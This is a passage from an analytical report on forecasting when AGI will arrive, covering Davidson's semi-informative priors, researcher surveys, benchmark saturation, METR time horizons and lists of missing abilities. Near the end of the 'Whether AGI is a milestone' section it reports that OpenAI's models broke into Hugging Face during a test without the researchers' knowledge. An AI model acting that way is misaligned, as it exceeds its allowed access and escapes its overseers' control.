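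Large language models make it hard to defend counting only research that passes Voss and Jovanović's test as work towards AGI. The best models now complete software tasks that take skilled people many hours. If this is progress towards AGI, it came from research that fails the test, and earlier research of the same sort deserves some credit too. If it isn't, as Voss and Jovanović believe, then the money now going into language models isn't effort towards AGI either and gives no reason to expect AGI sooner. A forecaster who dismisses the old record because it was narrow AI can't also treat today's spending as a surge of effort towards AGI, unless she can explain what changed.

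One could reasonably answer that the serious attempt at AGI began around 2012, when researchers worked out how to train neural networks with massive amounts of data and computing power. One language model can handle many kinds of task, which older programs could not, and some of the companies that build these models say openly that they want AGI.

Deutsch's claim of "no progress whatever" is harder to check against language models, because he defines general intelligence as the ability to create explanations and had already classed chatbots as unrelated programs. If AGI means doing the full range of human intellectual work, the claim is no longer believable. It can be defended only if success at more and more of that work brings researchers no closer to a program that can create explanations. In a LessWrong discussion of the essay, *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, one reader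 objected that probabilistic graphical models, which represent uncertain relationships between many variables, had been an important advance.

### How Davidson counts failures

Davidson's method treats the dispute over neglect as a numerical question. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and received a report each year saying how much AI research had been done and that AGI had not arrived, and he asks what that person should believe in 2021. The basic version treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, as Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-informative priors* explains.

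The traditional formula for such cases is Laplace's rule of succession. After n failures and no successes, it gives the next trial a 1 / (n + 2) chance of success. By 2020 there had been 64 years without AGI, so the rule gave a 1/66 chance of AGI in the following year and a 20% chance by 2036. Davidson rejects this result because the rule starts with a one-half chance of success before any failures, so a forecaster in 1956 would have expected AGI within a year with 50% probability and within ten years with 91%.

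He replaces the one half with a first-trial probability, p, which is the chance of success assigned to the first trial before anyone has seen a failure. After n failures:

chance that the next trial succeeds = 1 / (1/p + n)

To find the chance over the next m trials, one multiplies the chances that each of them fails and subtracts the product from one. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves:

chance of success within the next m trials = m / (1/p + n + m − 1)

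A first-trial probability of 1/300 means that a forecaster starting out would have given AGI an even chance of arriving within 299 years. Another setting, which Davidson calls the number of virtual successes, controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. The formulas here use his preferred value of 1. When each trial is a calendar year, halving this value lowers his central estimate for 2036 only from 4.2% to 3.6%.

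Choosing p is the hardest part, and Davidson does it by comparing AGI with other things people have tried to achieve.

| Comparison | First-trial probability it suggests | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field tried to build | Above 1/3,000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic estimate 1/50 | Most |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
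| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

For the ambitious technologies he lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. A list of successes leaves out the fields that failed, and his cautious estimate is meant to correct for this. The comparison with technologies under development in 2020 guards against predicting too many revolutions. If a forecaster gives a generous first-trial probability to each of ten fields whose researchers hope to transform the world, he will predict far more revolutions per decade than have occurred in the past.

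Davidson settles on 1/300, within a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100. He calls all of these arguments fairly weak and thinks others could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

### How much the old failures matter

By the end of 2026, 70 years will have passed since 1956 without AGI, assuming no existing system qualifies. Suppose a forecaster starts from Davidson's optimistic estimate of 1/50. Her probability of AGI in the next ten years is 10 / (50 + 70 + 10 − 1), or 7.8%. If she thinks the serious attempt began in 2012, she counts 14 failures instead of 70 and gets 10 / 73, or 13.7%. If she keeps all 70 failures but expects the next decade to contain as much effort as 50 ordinary years, she gets 50 / 169, or 30%.

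The table repeats the calculation for other starting points.

| First-trial probability | 70 failures, next 10 trials | 14 failures, next 10 trials | 70 failures, next 50 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 7.8% | 13.7% | 30% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 8.1% | 23% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.1% | 12% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.9% | 1.0% | 4.5% |

Ignoring 56 years of failure nearly doubles the estimated chance of AGI for someone who started at 1/50, but hardly changes it for someone who started at 1/300 or below. Seventy years without success did little to lower the estimate of someone who always expected the work to take centuries. The neglect argument is therefore least effective with the people who most need persuading, those who thought from the start that AGI would be extremely hard.

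The first-trial probability affects the results most. Moving it from 1/50 to 1/1,000 cuts the figures in the first column more than eightfold. The amount of effort in the next decade matters less, and the start date matters least. Davidson also found that the first-trial probability mattered more than any other input, which is a problem because it has the weakest evidence.

The same arithmetic undermines the common sceptical argument that AGI must be far away because researchers have long tried and failed to build it. On Davidson's analysis, anyone who in 2021 put the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5% was relying mainly on a belief that it would take hundreds or thousands of years, and hardly at all on the past failures. He tests this by moving the start date to 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always wanted to automate their work. If every year counts equally, the chance by 2036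 falls to about 0.2%. But technology advanced much more slowly in ancient times, and when he adjusts for this in three ways, all the years before 1956 count as between 139 and 220 modern ones. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance is then about 3%, compared with 4% for a start in 1956.

In these terms, Voss and Jovanović's claim lowers n, the number of past failures, because most AI research was not an attempt at AGI. It also implies that a properly directed programme could raise m, the number of trials to come. Deutsch's claim also removes the past failures, but it rules out future trials until researchers have the right idea. With p at 1/50 and no past failures, ten real trials would give a 17% chance of success, whereas ten years of well-funded work on the wrong problem would give no chance because none of it would count as a trial.

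### Counting researchers and computing power

A calendar year is a crude measure of effort, since far more people work on AI now than in 1960. Davidson therefore tries a second definition, in which a trial is a 1% increase in all the AI research ever done. He uses percentages because research tends to have diminishing returns. In a standard economic model from Jones (1995), technology advances according to:

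dA/dt = δ × L × A^φ

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, δ is a constant, and φ describes how existing knowledge affects new work. Over the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology improved at a roughly constant percentage rate. This pattern implies that φ is below 1, so a field must keep adding researchers just to maintain its rate of improvement.

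To link this definition to the calendar, Davidson assumes that a typical field grows at 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014, and gets one year's worth of trials each year. The number of AI papers had been growing at about 11% a year, which gives AI about 2.5 times as many trials. The 64 years to 2020 count as 159 failures and the 16 years to 2036 as 40 trials, so the chance becomes 40 / (300 + 159 + 40 − 1), or 8%. This is only double the calendar-year figure, because faster growth adds to the past failures as well as to the future trials.

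In a third definition, a trial is a 1% increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI system so far. Davidson starts with the computing power one dollar could buy in 1956. By 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train, cheaper computing had added 11 orders of magnitude and higher spending nearly seven more. He assumes that by 2036 computing will be another hundred times cheaper and the most expensive training run will cost either $100 million or $100 billion. He also assumes that five doublings of computing power are worth one doubling of research effort. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 7% with the lower spending and 13% with the higher. Comparisons with the brain and with evolution raise his central figure to 15%, largely because they justify a later start date.

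| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, with a late start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

These are the chances of AGI by 2036 as of the end of 2020. The late start is 2000 for the first two rows. For computing power, it is when developers could first afford enough to run a human brain. Davidson's overall estimate combines the three definitions and gives a 10% initial weight to the possibility that AGI can't be built. The result is 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%. His central estimate for 2100 is 20%.

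### What the method leaves out

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* called the method useless, partly because AI research had no clear-cut "first trial" to assign a probability to. The length of a trial does distort Laplace's rule, whose 91% chance of AGI within ten years rises to 99% if each trial lasts a month. Davidson partly answers the objection by first choosing a chance of success over a longer period, such as 25% in a century, and deriving the first-trial probability from that. Shorter trials then each get a smaller chance, and the forecast stays the same. But the 25% is still a judgement that can't be settled with data.

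A more serious limitation in 2026 is that Davidson's isolated forecaster doesn't know what AI systems can do. She treats a decade that produced ChatGPT the same as a decade of stagnation if the inputs were the same and neither produced AGI. Davidson designed the method this way because he wanted a starting point that people could adjust with other evidence, and he said it would be of little use where the excluded evidence was strong. When staff at Epoch AI weighed five models of AI timelines against one another, they gave Davidson's model 28% of the total weight, second to Cotra's at 50%.

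The method is more useful for checking arguments about past failure than for predicting when AGI will arrive. It shows that the long history of failure to build AGI is a good reason to doubt some very confident forecasts that it will arrive soon, but doesn't justify ruling it out in the next few decades.

### The growth of investment

AGI is no longer a neglected goal by most standards. In 2021 Davidson could point to several well-funded organisations explicitly trying to build it, including DeepMind and OpenAI. Spending on computing power for the largest training runs grew more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018. Sarma and colleagues report that the leaders of some top AI companies expect AGI within one to four years. Sarma and colleagues also trust investment as a signal, because investors lose money if they are wrong. But investors can make money from products that fall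 well short of AGI, so their spending is weaker evidence about AGI than about the market for AI.

Davidson's own estimate has meanwhile fallen. He calculated in advance that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 would drop from 8.0% to 4.6%, partly because fewer years would remain. Whether the new investment should raise it again depends on what that investment buys.

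Suppose AI research has been growing at 11% a year, and for the next decade companies employ five times as many researchers as this trend implies. The total amount of research ever done would grow about tenfold in that time, instead of nearly threefold. If a trial is a fixed percentage increase in the total, five times the staff produces only 2.2 times as many trials, or 22 instead of 10. The forecaster who started at 1/50 and counts 70 failures would then put the chance of AGI within the decade at 16%, rather than the 30% she got by assuming 50 trials.

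Without diminishing returns, every year of a researcher's work counts equally, and ordinary growth of 11% would put almost twice as much work into the next ten years as into the field's entire past. The 70 past trials would be followed by about 129 more, and her chance would be 52% even without any extra hiring. Davidson rejects this way of counting because it concentrates most of the probability in a period of about 20 years, which seems far too precise for a problem that nobody understands well. His objection is persuasive, but it means the forecast depends as much on how fast returns diminish as on how much companies spend.

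The old record could therefore mislead in either direction. It makes AGI look too distant if earlier researchers lacked the means for a serious attempt and today's companies have them. But effort cannot keep growing at its present rate indefinitely. Davidson calculates that growth of 12.9% a year from an estimated 22,000 AI researchers would require 360 million by 2100, about 5% of the world's current population. Once the number of researchers levels off, each further percentage increase in the total effort to date takes longer than the last. And if Voss and Jovanović are right that generative AI contributes nothing to AGI, much of the money buys no trials, and a forecaster who counts it as effort will expect AGI too soon.

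## Whether the target can be placed on a curve

To get a date for AGI from a curve, a forecaster needs to know how the curve will continue and how high it must rise to reach AGI. Disputes about doubling times and research effort concern only how the curve will continue. Some critics argue that even a correct curve would not give a date, because nobody knows what level on it corresponds to AGI.

### A predictable line with no known threshold

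Yudkowsky and the researcher Nate Soares make this argument in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?* they accept that a line that has been straight for many years will often stay straight for another year or two. Their example is perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts text. If the model gave probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N words that actually came next in a passage, then:

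perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20, as if it were guessing among 20 equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, and a forecaster can project the decline. But nobody could have known which perplexity a model would need to play chess at a given standard without building the model and testing it. Yudkowsky and Soares think the same is true of the level at which an AI system could kill everyone, so their book gives no date for it.

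A measure of progress can rise smoothly while ability changes abruptly. Suppose a job has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish 0.6% of such jobs. At 99% it will finish 37%, and at 99.9% it will finish 90%. A chart of accuracy per step would show a modest rise while the system went from useless to fairly dependable. Anyone who knew that the job had 100 steps could have predicted this change, but nobody has a comparable description of AGI.

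Forecasters can sometimes predict an unfamiliar event from an ordinary trend. In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky gives the example of water that has warmed from 70 to 150 degrees Fahrenheit, which shows no bubbles but will predictably bubble at 212. In January 2020, some people likewise foresaw full hospitals from the growth in a small number of COVID-19 cases. Karnofsky hoped to forecast AI in the same way from the size and cost of models. In both examples, however, people could find the threshold from earlier experience, because they had seen water boil and knew how many beds hospitals had.

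Karnofsky himself doubted that anyone could chart how capable AI systems are without experts fiercely disputing the vertical axis. AI has not gained abilities in the order that people do. A program beat the world chess champion in 1997, but researchers in 2013 still found it challenging to get programs to tell photographs of dogs from photographs of cats. Even a child's progress would be hard to extrapolate for someone who had never seen a child grow up, because nothing about an eight-year-old shows that she is a third of the way to being able to start a business.

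In the 2013 MIRI review, Luke Muehlhauser wrote that a measure is usable only if progress on it is regular and a given level of it reliably implies AGI. He knew of no measure that met both conditions. Chess ratings met them only for the narrower question of when a program would beat the world champion. Some forecasters had tried to measure the share of human abilities that software could match, but Muehlhauser objected that nobody knew how to divide up human abilities or how much each one mattered.

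The argument is decisive against perplexity but weaker against METR's time horizon, which has a practical meaning because METR derives it from how long people take to do the same tasks. A system with a horizon of 167 hours has an even chance of completing a job of the kind tested that would take a person a month of full-time work. Whether such a system should count as AGI remains an open question.

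### Two questions about nearly the same event

If it is unclear how high the target sits on the curve, forecasts should shift when its definition does, and they shift by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, asking some about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and others about full automation of labour.

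The HLMI question was about when machines could outdo human workers at every task, and the other question was about when they could do so in every occupation. For both, respondents were told to consider what was feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to ignore work for which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation, and the two dates should be close. In the combined forecasts they are 69 years apart, with 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

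Earlier surveys found a similar gap, as the 2016 figures that Karnofsky cites show, and so did a later one. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the fourth round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 | 77 |
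| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Expectations have moved earlier on both questions, and the gap has narrowed since 2022, but the gap is still three times as long as the 18 years that the 2024 respondents expected to wait for HLMI. Portfolio reports that about 10% of those invited to the newest survey replied and that 1,580 remained in the analysis. It adds that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because these companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its sample. The answers were more than 18 months old when they were published.

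Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before they dated full automation of labour, respondents had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job likely to be among the last automated. Working through particular jobs may have made the obstacles more vivid. Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations", or answered about adoption despite the instructions. Karnofsky thinks the researchers weren't thinking very hard about the questions, because their 2016 answers put the automation of AI research at about 2104, four decades after the date they gave for machines doing every task.

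Even when the definition stays the same, forecasts depend on whether respondents are asked for years or probabilities. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the year by which HLMI would reach a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. Those who gave years put the 50% point 17 years away, and those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. This 17-year difference is slightly larger than the 10 to 15 years that Sarma and colleagues give for framing effects within a single definition.

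Another problem is that researchers' general forecasts can change sharply while their forecasts for specific tasks barely change. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. The dates for the 32 specific tasks included in both surveys moved by an average of only one year, so changed expectations about those tasks do not explain the much larger shifts in the general forecasts.

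Either date alone is misleading, and readers who see only one usually see the earlier. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* found that the HLMI results had been reported far more widely than those for full automation of labour, and it merged the two sets of results into a single estimate. The name HLMI is also ambiguous. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used it in 2016 for machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person, a much lower bar than doing every task. Sarma and colleagues at one point attach this easier definition to the 2023 survey's results.

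These findings undermine the use of surveys to place AGI on a curve, because the dates researchers give do not follow logically from the definitions they receive. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, still reach very different conclusions when they use the same definition, so the findings do not show that all disagreement is about definitions.

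### Tests that run out

AI systems have reached top marks on tests without settling the argument about AGI, even though everyone can see when a system reaches a top mark. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them.

AI systems took little more than a year to saturate Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of difficult mathematics problems. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43, then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores are not strictly comparable,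 because the correction dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

AI systems improved faster on the ARC-AGI tests, which consist of puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, has replaced them as AI systems caught up. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the first version in July 2026. For the third version, released that March, the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported a score of 0.5% for the best of the leading models, although people could solve every environment in the test. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% on this version in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored either 63% or 99.9% in September.

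The foundation measured both of Astra's scores itself on the same day, as it describes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The scores differ because the tests used different harnesses, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. The lower score is from a standard harness that works the same way for every company's models, and the higher one is from a harness with features that OpenAI designed to help its model manage what it has seen so far. OpenAI claims in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3". The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models and says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

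Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, hinted that Astra might mark the start of the AGI era, according to *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, disputed that Astra is AGI, as Expansión reports in *AGI has arrived* (2026). In early October, Cybernews polled 103 researchers, defining AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, including tasks outside its original training, at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought such a system already existed.

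The researchers in the same poll agreed little on what would count as AGI. Another 43.7% expected it within five years, bringing the number who thought it was here or close to 68. But 54 of the 103 said that reaching it would take a fundamental discovery, so at least 19 people must have given both answers. They may expect the discovery soon, or they may have had different ideas of AGI in mind for the two questions. The sample is too small to show what researchers in general believe.

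Passing a test can't prove that a system is AGI if lesser systems can also pass, and it is weak evidence if they often do. Suppose a forecaster gives a new model a 10% chance of being AGI and is certain that any AGI would pass a particular test. If a lesser system would have a 5% chance of passing, a pass raises her probability to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05), or 69%. If a lesser system would have a 50% chance, a pass raises it only to 18%. In both cases, a failure would show that the model is not AGI.

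People tend to underestimate how easily a system short of general intelligence can pass a test for it. *The AI Progress Paradox*, a post from 2023, explains that people once assumed a chess program would have to master thinking, because the only chess players they knew were human. Then programmers built good chess programs that searched through possible moves and could do nothing else. Most people would also have said that a top mark in an advanced school biology exam required a lot of reasoning, but GPT-4 got one using what the post calls shallow reasoning and an enormous store of knowledge.

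Driving shows the same pattern without an exam. By 2023, driverless cars had covered millions of miles on public roads, but new difficulties kept appearing. People disabled the cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods, and one car drove into wet concrete. Engineers could discover these problems only after they had solved the ordinary ones. In the same way, success on a test for AGI may reveal a part of the problem that nobody had thought to test.

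Defenders of fast timelines call this moving the goalposts, and they have a point. The same post argued that language models were succeeding only at tasks a person could finish in a few minutes without revising anything, and predicted that AGI would take decades. Models now complete software tasks that take people many hours, so that limit no longer holds. A sceptic who drops a test after a system passes it may have learned something about the test, or may be protecting a conclusion. We can tell which by asking her before the test what result would change her mind.

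### Whether AGI is a milestone at all

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think the search for the right threshold is misguided. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they argue that no level of capability will produce sudden effects just because a system has reached it. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose first explosion was unmistakable and had immediate consequences. In their view, if a company announced that it had built AGI, businesses and governments would learn little about what to do next.

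Their main reason is that new technology changes an economy only as people adopt it, which means redesigning products, retraining staff and rewriting rules. Sarma and colleagues, who cite other work by the pair, note that American manufacturing as a whole saw productivity gains from electricity two to four decades after factories began to adopt it. They distinguish between when a capability exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when society measurably changes. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

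AI may spread faster than electricity did. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch, and Sarma and colleagues suggest that sufficiently capable systems could help with their own deployment. This answers only part of the argument, because opening a chatbot takes much less effort than reorganising a factory around a new source of power.

The stronger objection is that some consequences do not depend on adoption. According to Insider.gr, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the knowledge of the OpenAI researchers running it. A system that could automate AI research might also matter greatly even if only its developer used it. But both examples concern particular capabilities, and a system could have either one without being AGI. So even if Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong that no threshold has sudden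 effects, they may still be right that AGI is a poor choice of threshold.

### What to forecast instead

One response is to forecast a narrower event with a clear test. Many forecasters now predict when an automated coder, an AI system that could do all the programming at an AI company, will arrive. Others project how often AI will succeed at a defined set of tasks. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged how well language models did over 6,000 text-based work tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If recent trends persist, they expect success rates of 88% to 97% on most such tasks by 2030.

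A figure like that could come from a rough extrapolation. Success rates cannot pass 100%, so it makes sense to extend the log-odds, which have no upper limit. A rise from 60% to 70% in five quarters takes the log-odds from 0.41 to 0.85. At the same pace, they would reach about 2.4 at the start of 2030, which is a success rate of 92%.

A narrow target lets people find out whose forecast was right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* could check a survey's forecasts within about a year, whereas a forecast of AGI in 2047 can't be checked that soon. But the narrow event may be weak evidence about AGI. Mertens and colleagues count work of "minimally sufficient quality", and only on text tasks that a language model could attempt. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasting sites probably give earlier dates than surveys because the sites have to define AGI by verifiable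 criteria, and narrower criteria are easier to meet. In July 2026, one such site, Metaculus, listed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. A forecaster who still wants a date for AGI must estimate how long it will take to follow the narrower event, and that estimate again depends on a vague definition of AGI.

Another response is to define AGI as a chosen time horizon on METR's curve and defend the choice. The table starts from the 16-hour horizon of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and uses METR's fast and slow doubling times.

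| Threshold | Doublings needed | Date if each takes 89 days | Date if each takes 207 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours) | 1.3 | July 2026 | December 2026 |
| Working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | January 2027 | February 2028 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | November 2027 | February 2030 |
| Five working years (10,000 hours) | 9.3 | June 2028 | June 2031 |

The best answer to the charge that the target is too vague is that, on an exponential curve, people who disagree enormously about what counts as AGI can still roughly agree on when it will come. Five working years is 250 times as long as a working week, but raising the threshold from a week to five years delays the date by only two years at the fast rate and four and a half at the slow one.

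The answer works only if AGI lies somewhere on the curve. If AGI needs an ability that METR's tasks do not require, such as learning a job over months from colleagues, no horizon on those tasks implies AGI and Muehlhauser's second condition fails. METR found that models are weaker at work that needs judgement, which is a reason to doubt that AGI lies on the curve. The higher thresholds are also very hard to test, because METR would have to pay skilled people to spend a year on a year-long task to calibrate it. Sarma and colleagues propose a more modest use of long tasks, in which governments would treat the automation of software projects lasting several weeks as a signal to reconsider forecasts that AGI is distant. This does not require claiming that such a system is AGI.

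A forecaster can also keep the vague target and report a range. Muehlhauser did so in 2013, when he thought it unreasonable to be 70% confident that AI was less than 30 years away, or 70% confident that it was more than 100 years away. That leaves more than a 30% chance that AI arrives after 2043 or never, and more than a 30% chance that it arrives before 2113. Such a range reflects how little anyone knows, and governments can use it to prepare for several possibilities. But events can hardly prove it wrong, and it mixes uncertainty about the future with uncertainty about what AGI means. Someone who isn't sure whether AGI means HLMI or full automation of labour might give a range from 2042 to 2098 based on the latest survey, and evidence about AI progress would not remove the part of that range that comes from the definition.

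The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to make a vague target checkable by letting a panel of experts vote on whether AGI has arrived. Its report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, describes a survey from April and May 2026 in which the median expert saw an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median expert expects that agreement to come in 2050. The definition is demanding, since AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

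A vote can answer the question without a perfect test, but panellists then have to predict one another's opinions as well as the technology. The results are easy to misread. In an earlier survey, the average expert thought that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that a scenario of rapid progress fitted best. According to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first presented this figure as the probability of the scenario and corrected the wording after critics objected. An expert who is almost certain that the rapid scenario will not happen could still expect 23% of the panel to choose it, because some panellists always judge progress more generously than others.

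## Forecasting from a list of missing abilities

A forecaster who doubts that any existing trend leads to AGI can instead list the abilities that general intelligence requires and mark those that the best current systems lack. She then judges how hard each missing ability will be to achieve and whether research on it is advancing. She uses these judgements to estimate a date, or decides that she cannot give one.

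If AGI needs every item on the list, it arrives when the last gap closes:

arrival of AGI = the latest of the dates on which the separate gaps close

Suppose a forecaster expects AI to gain four missing abilities by 2028 and a fifth in 2045. Her forecast for artificial general intelligence is then 2045, and it would not change if she were wrong by several years about the other four. The method therefore depends most on the hardest ability, which is usually the one researchers understand least.

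### Lists from people who doubt language models

Voss and Jovanović list twelve requirements for AGI, including learning objects and actions in real time, reasoning about one's own reasoning, and using both short-term and long-term memory. In 2023 they thought it extremely unlikely that minor improvements would turn language models into AGI. Such a model acquires nearly all its knowledge before release. Engineers can't simply keep training it afterwards, because a neural network that learns a new task may get worse at its old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Voss and Jovanović also argued that a model built on correlations between words cannot reason robustly.

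As a remedy, they propose a cognitive architecture in which memory, learning and reasoning work together from the start. They think earlier architectures did poorly because they were too modular and inefficient and lacked a deep theory of learning. They give no date for AGI, and they expect early versions to do very badly on existing benchmarks, so outsiders would have trouble telling a promising architecture from a failing one.

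Other sceptics list unsolved research problems instead of mental faculties. One such list has six entries.

| Problem | What a system would have to do |
|---|---|
| Hierarchical planning | Break a task into subtasks and those into smaller ones, from making a sandwich down to stepping over the cat on the way to the kitchen |
| Continual learning | Go on learning after its developers release it |
| Learning from video | Work out from moving images how the world behaves |
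| Data efficiency | Learn from a few examples, as people do, instead of thousands |
| Generalisation | Cope with things unlike those in its training data |
| Reliability | Match people on tasks that they get right 99.999% of the time |

Someone who believes that language models have made no progress on any of the six missing abilities can reasonably think AGI very unlikely within five to ten years. But she has no basis for estimating whether it is 30 years away or 120, because each ability is a problem in basic science and nobody knows how researchers will solve it.

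Video is harder to learn from than text because text comes in ready-made units. A language model can assign a probability to each possible next word, but a single pixel means nothing by itself, and there are too many possible next frames to do the same for video. A useful system therefore has to predict events, such as a car stopping at a red light. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that an intuitive grasp of the physical world may need more fundamental advances, according to Khoja and Hiscott's *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025). In September 2026 he called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as reported in Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026).

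### Ten abilities from human intelligence tests

Researchers who choose the list themselves can easily choose one that favours their own approach. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to avoid this by borrowing a list from psychology. They count a system as AGI if its thinking is at least as versatile and capable as that of a well-educated adult. The 33 authors include Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory behind the list.

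That theory, named after Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, comes from more than a century of tests on people. Psychologists grouped the underlying abilities by which test results rise and fall together. Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities, left out physical skills, and gave each ability 10% of the total. They count a system that scores 100% as an AGI. The table shows how many of the ten points for each ability they gave to OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

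| Ability | What it includes | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding documents, composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning and keeping new information | 0 | 0 |
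| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts fluently without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Ten of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained came from processing images and sound, which GPT-4 could not do at all in these tests. Another 13 came from mathematics and reasoning. The storage score stayed at zero, although the storage tests are simple by human standards, such as recalling a shopping list from an earlier conversation or formatting a balance sheet the way the user explained a few days ago.

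Two careful graders could give the same system different total scores, because Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks and give examples but leave a person to judge whether the system can do them. They advise graders to rephrase the questions or use similar new ones, because companies sometimes train their models on material very close to the tests.

In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, although several stronger models had come out. Researchers have kept using the old figures. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) takes its scores for a leading model from the table Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2025.

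### How an average can hide a disabling gap

A system with full marks in nine of the ten areas and none in long-term memory storage would score 90%. Yet an accountancy firm using it would have to explain every day how a client wants its reports laid out. Hendrycks and colleagues use nearly the same example and call the condition "amnesia". They recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

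The gap affects the result differently when the scores are combined in other ways. For example, the geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, so it is zero if any score is zero.

| System | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% in every area | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 100% in nine areas, 10% in memory storage | 91% | 79% | 10% |
| 100% in nine areas, none in memory storage | 90% | 0% | 0% |
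| GPT-5 as scored in 2025 | 57% | 0% | 0% |

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looks for a middle course with the generalised mean:

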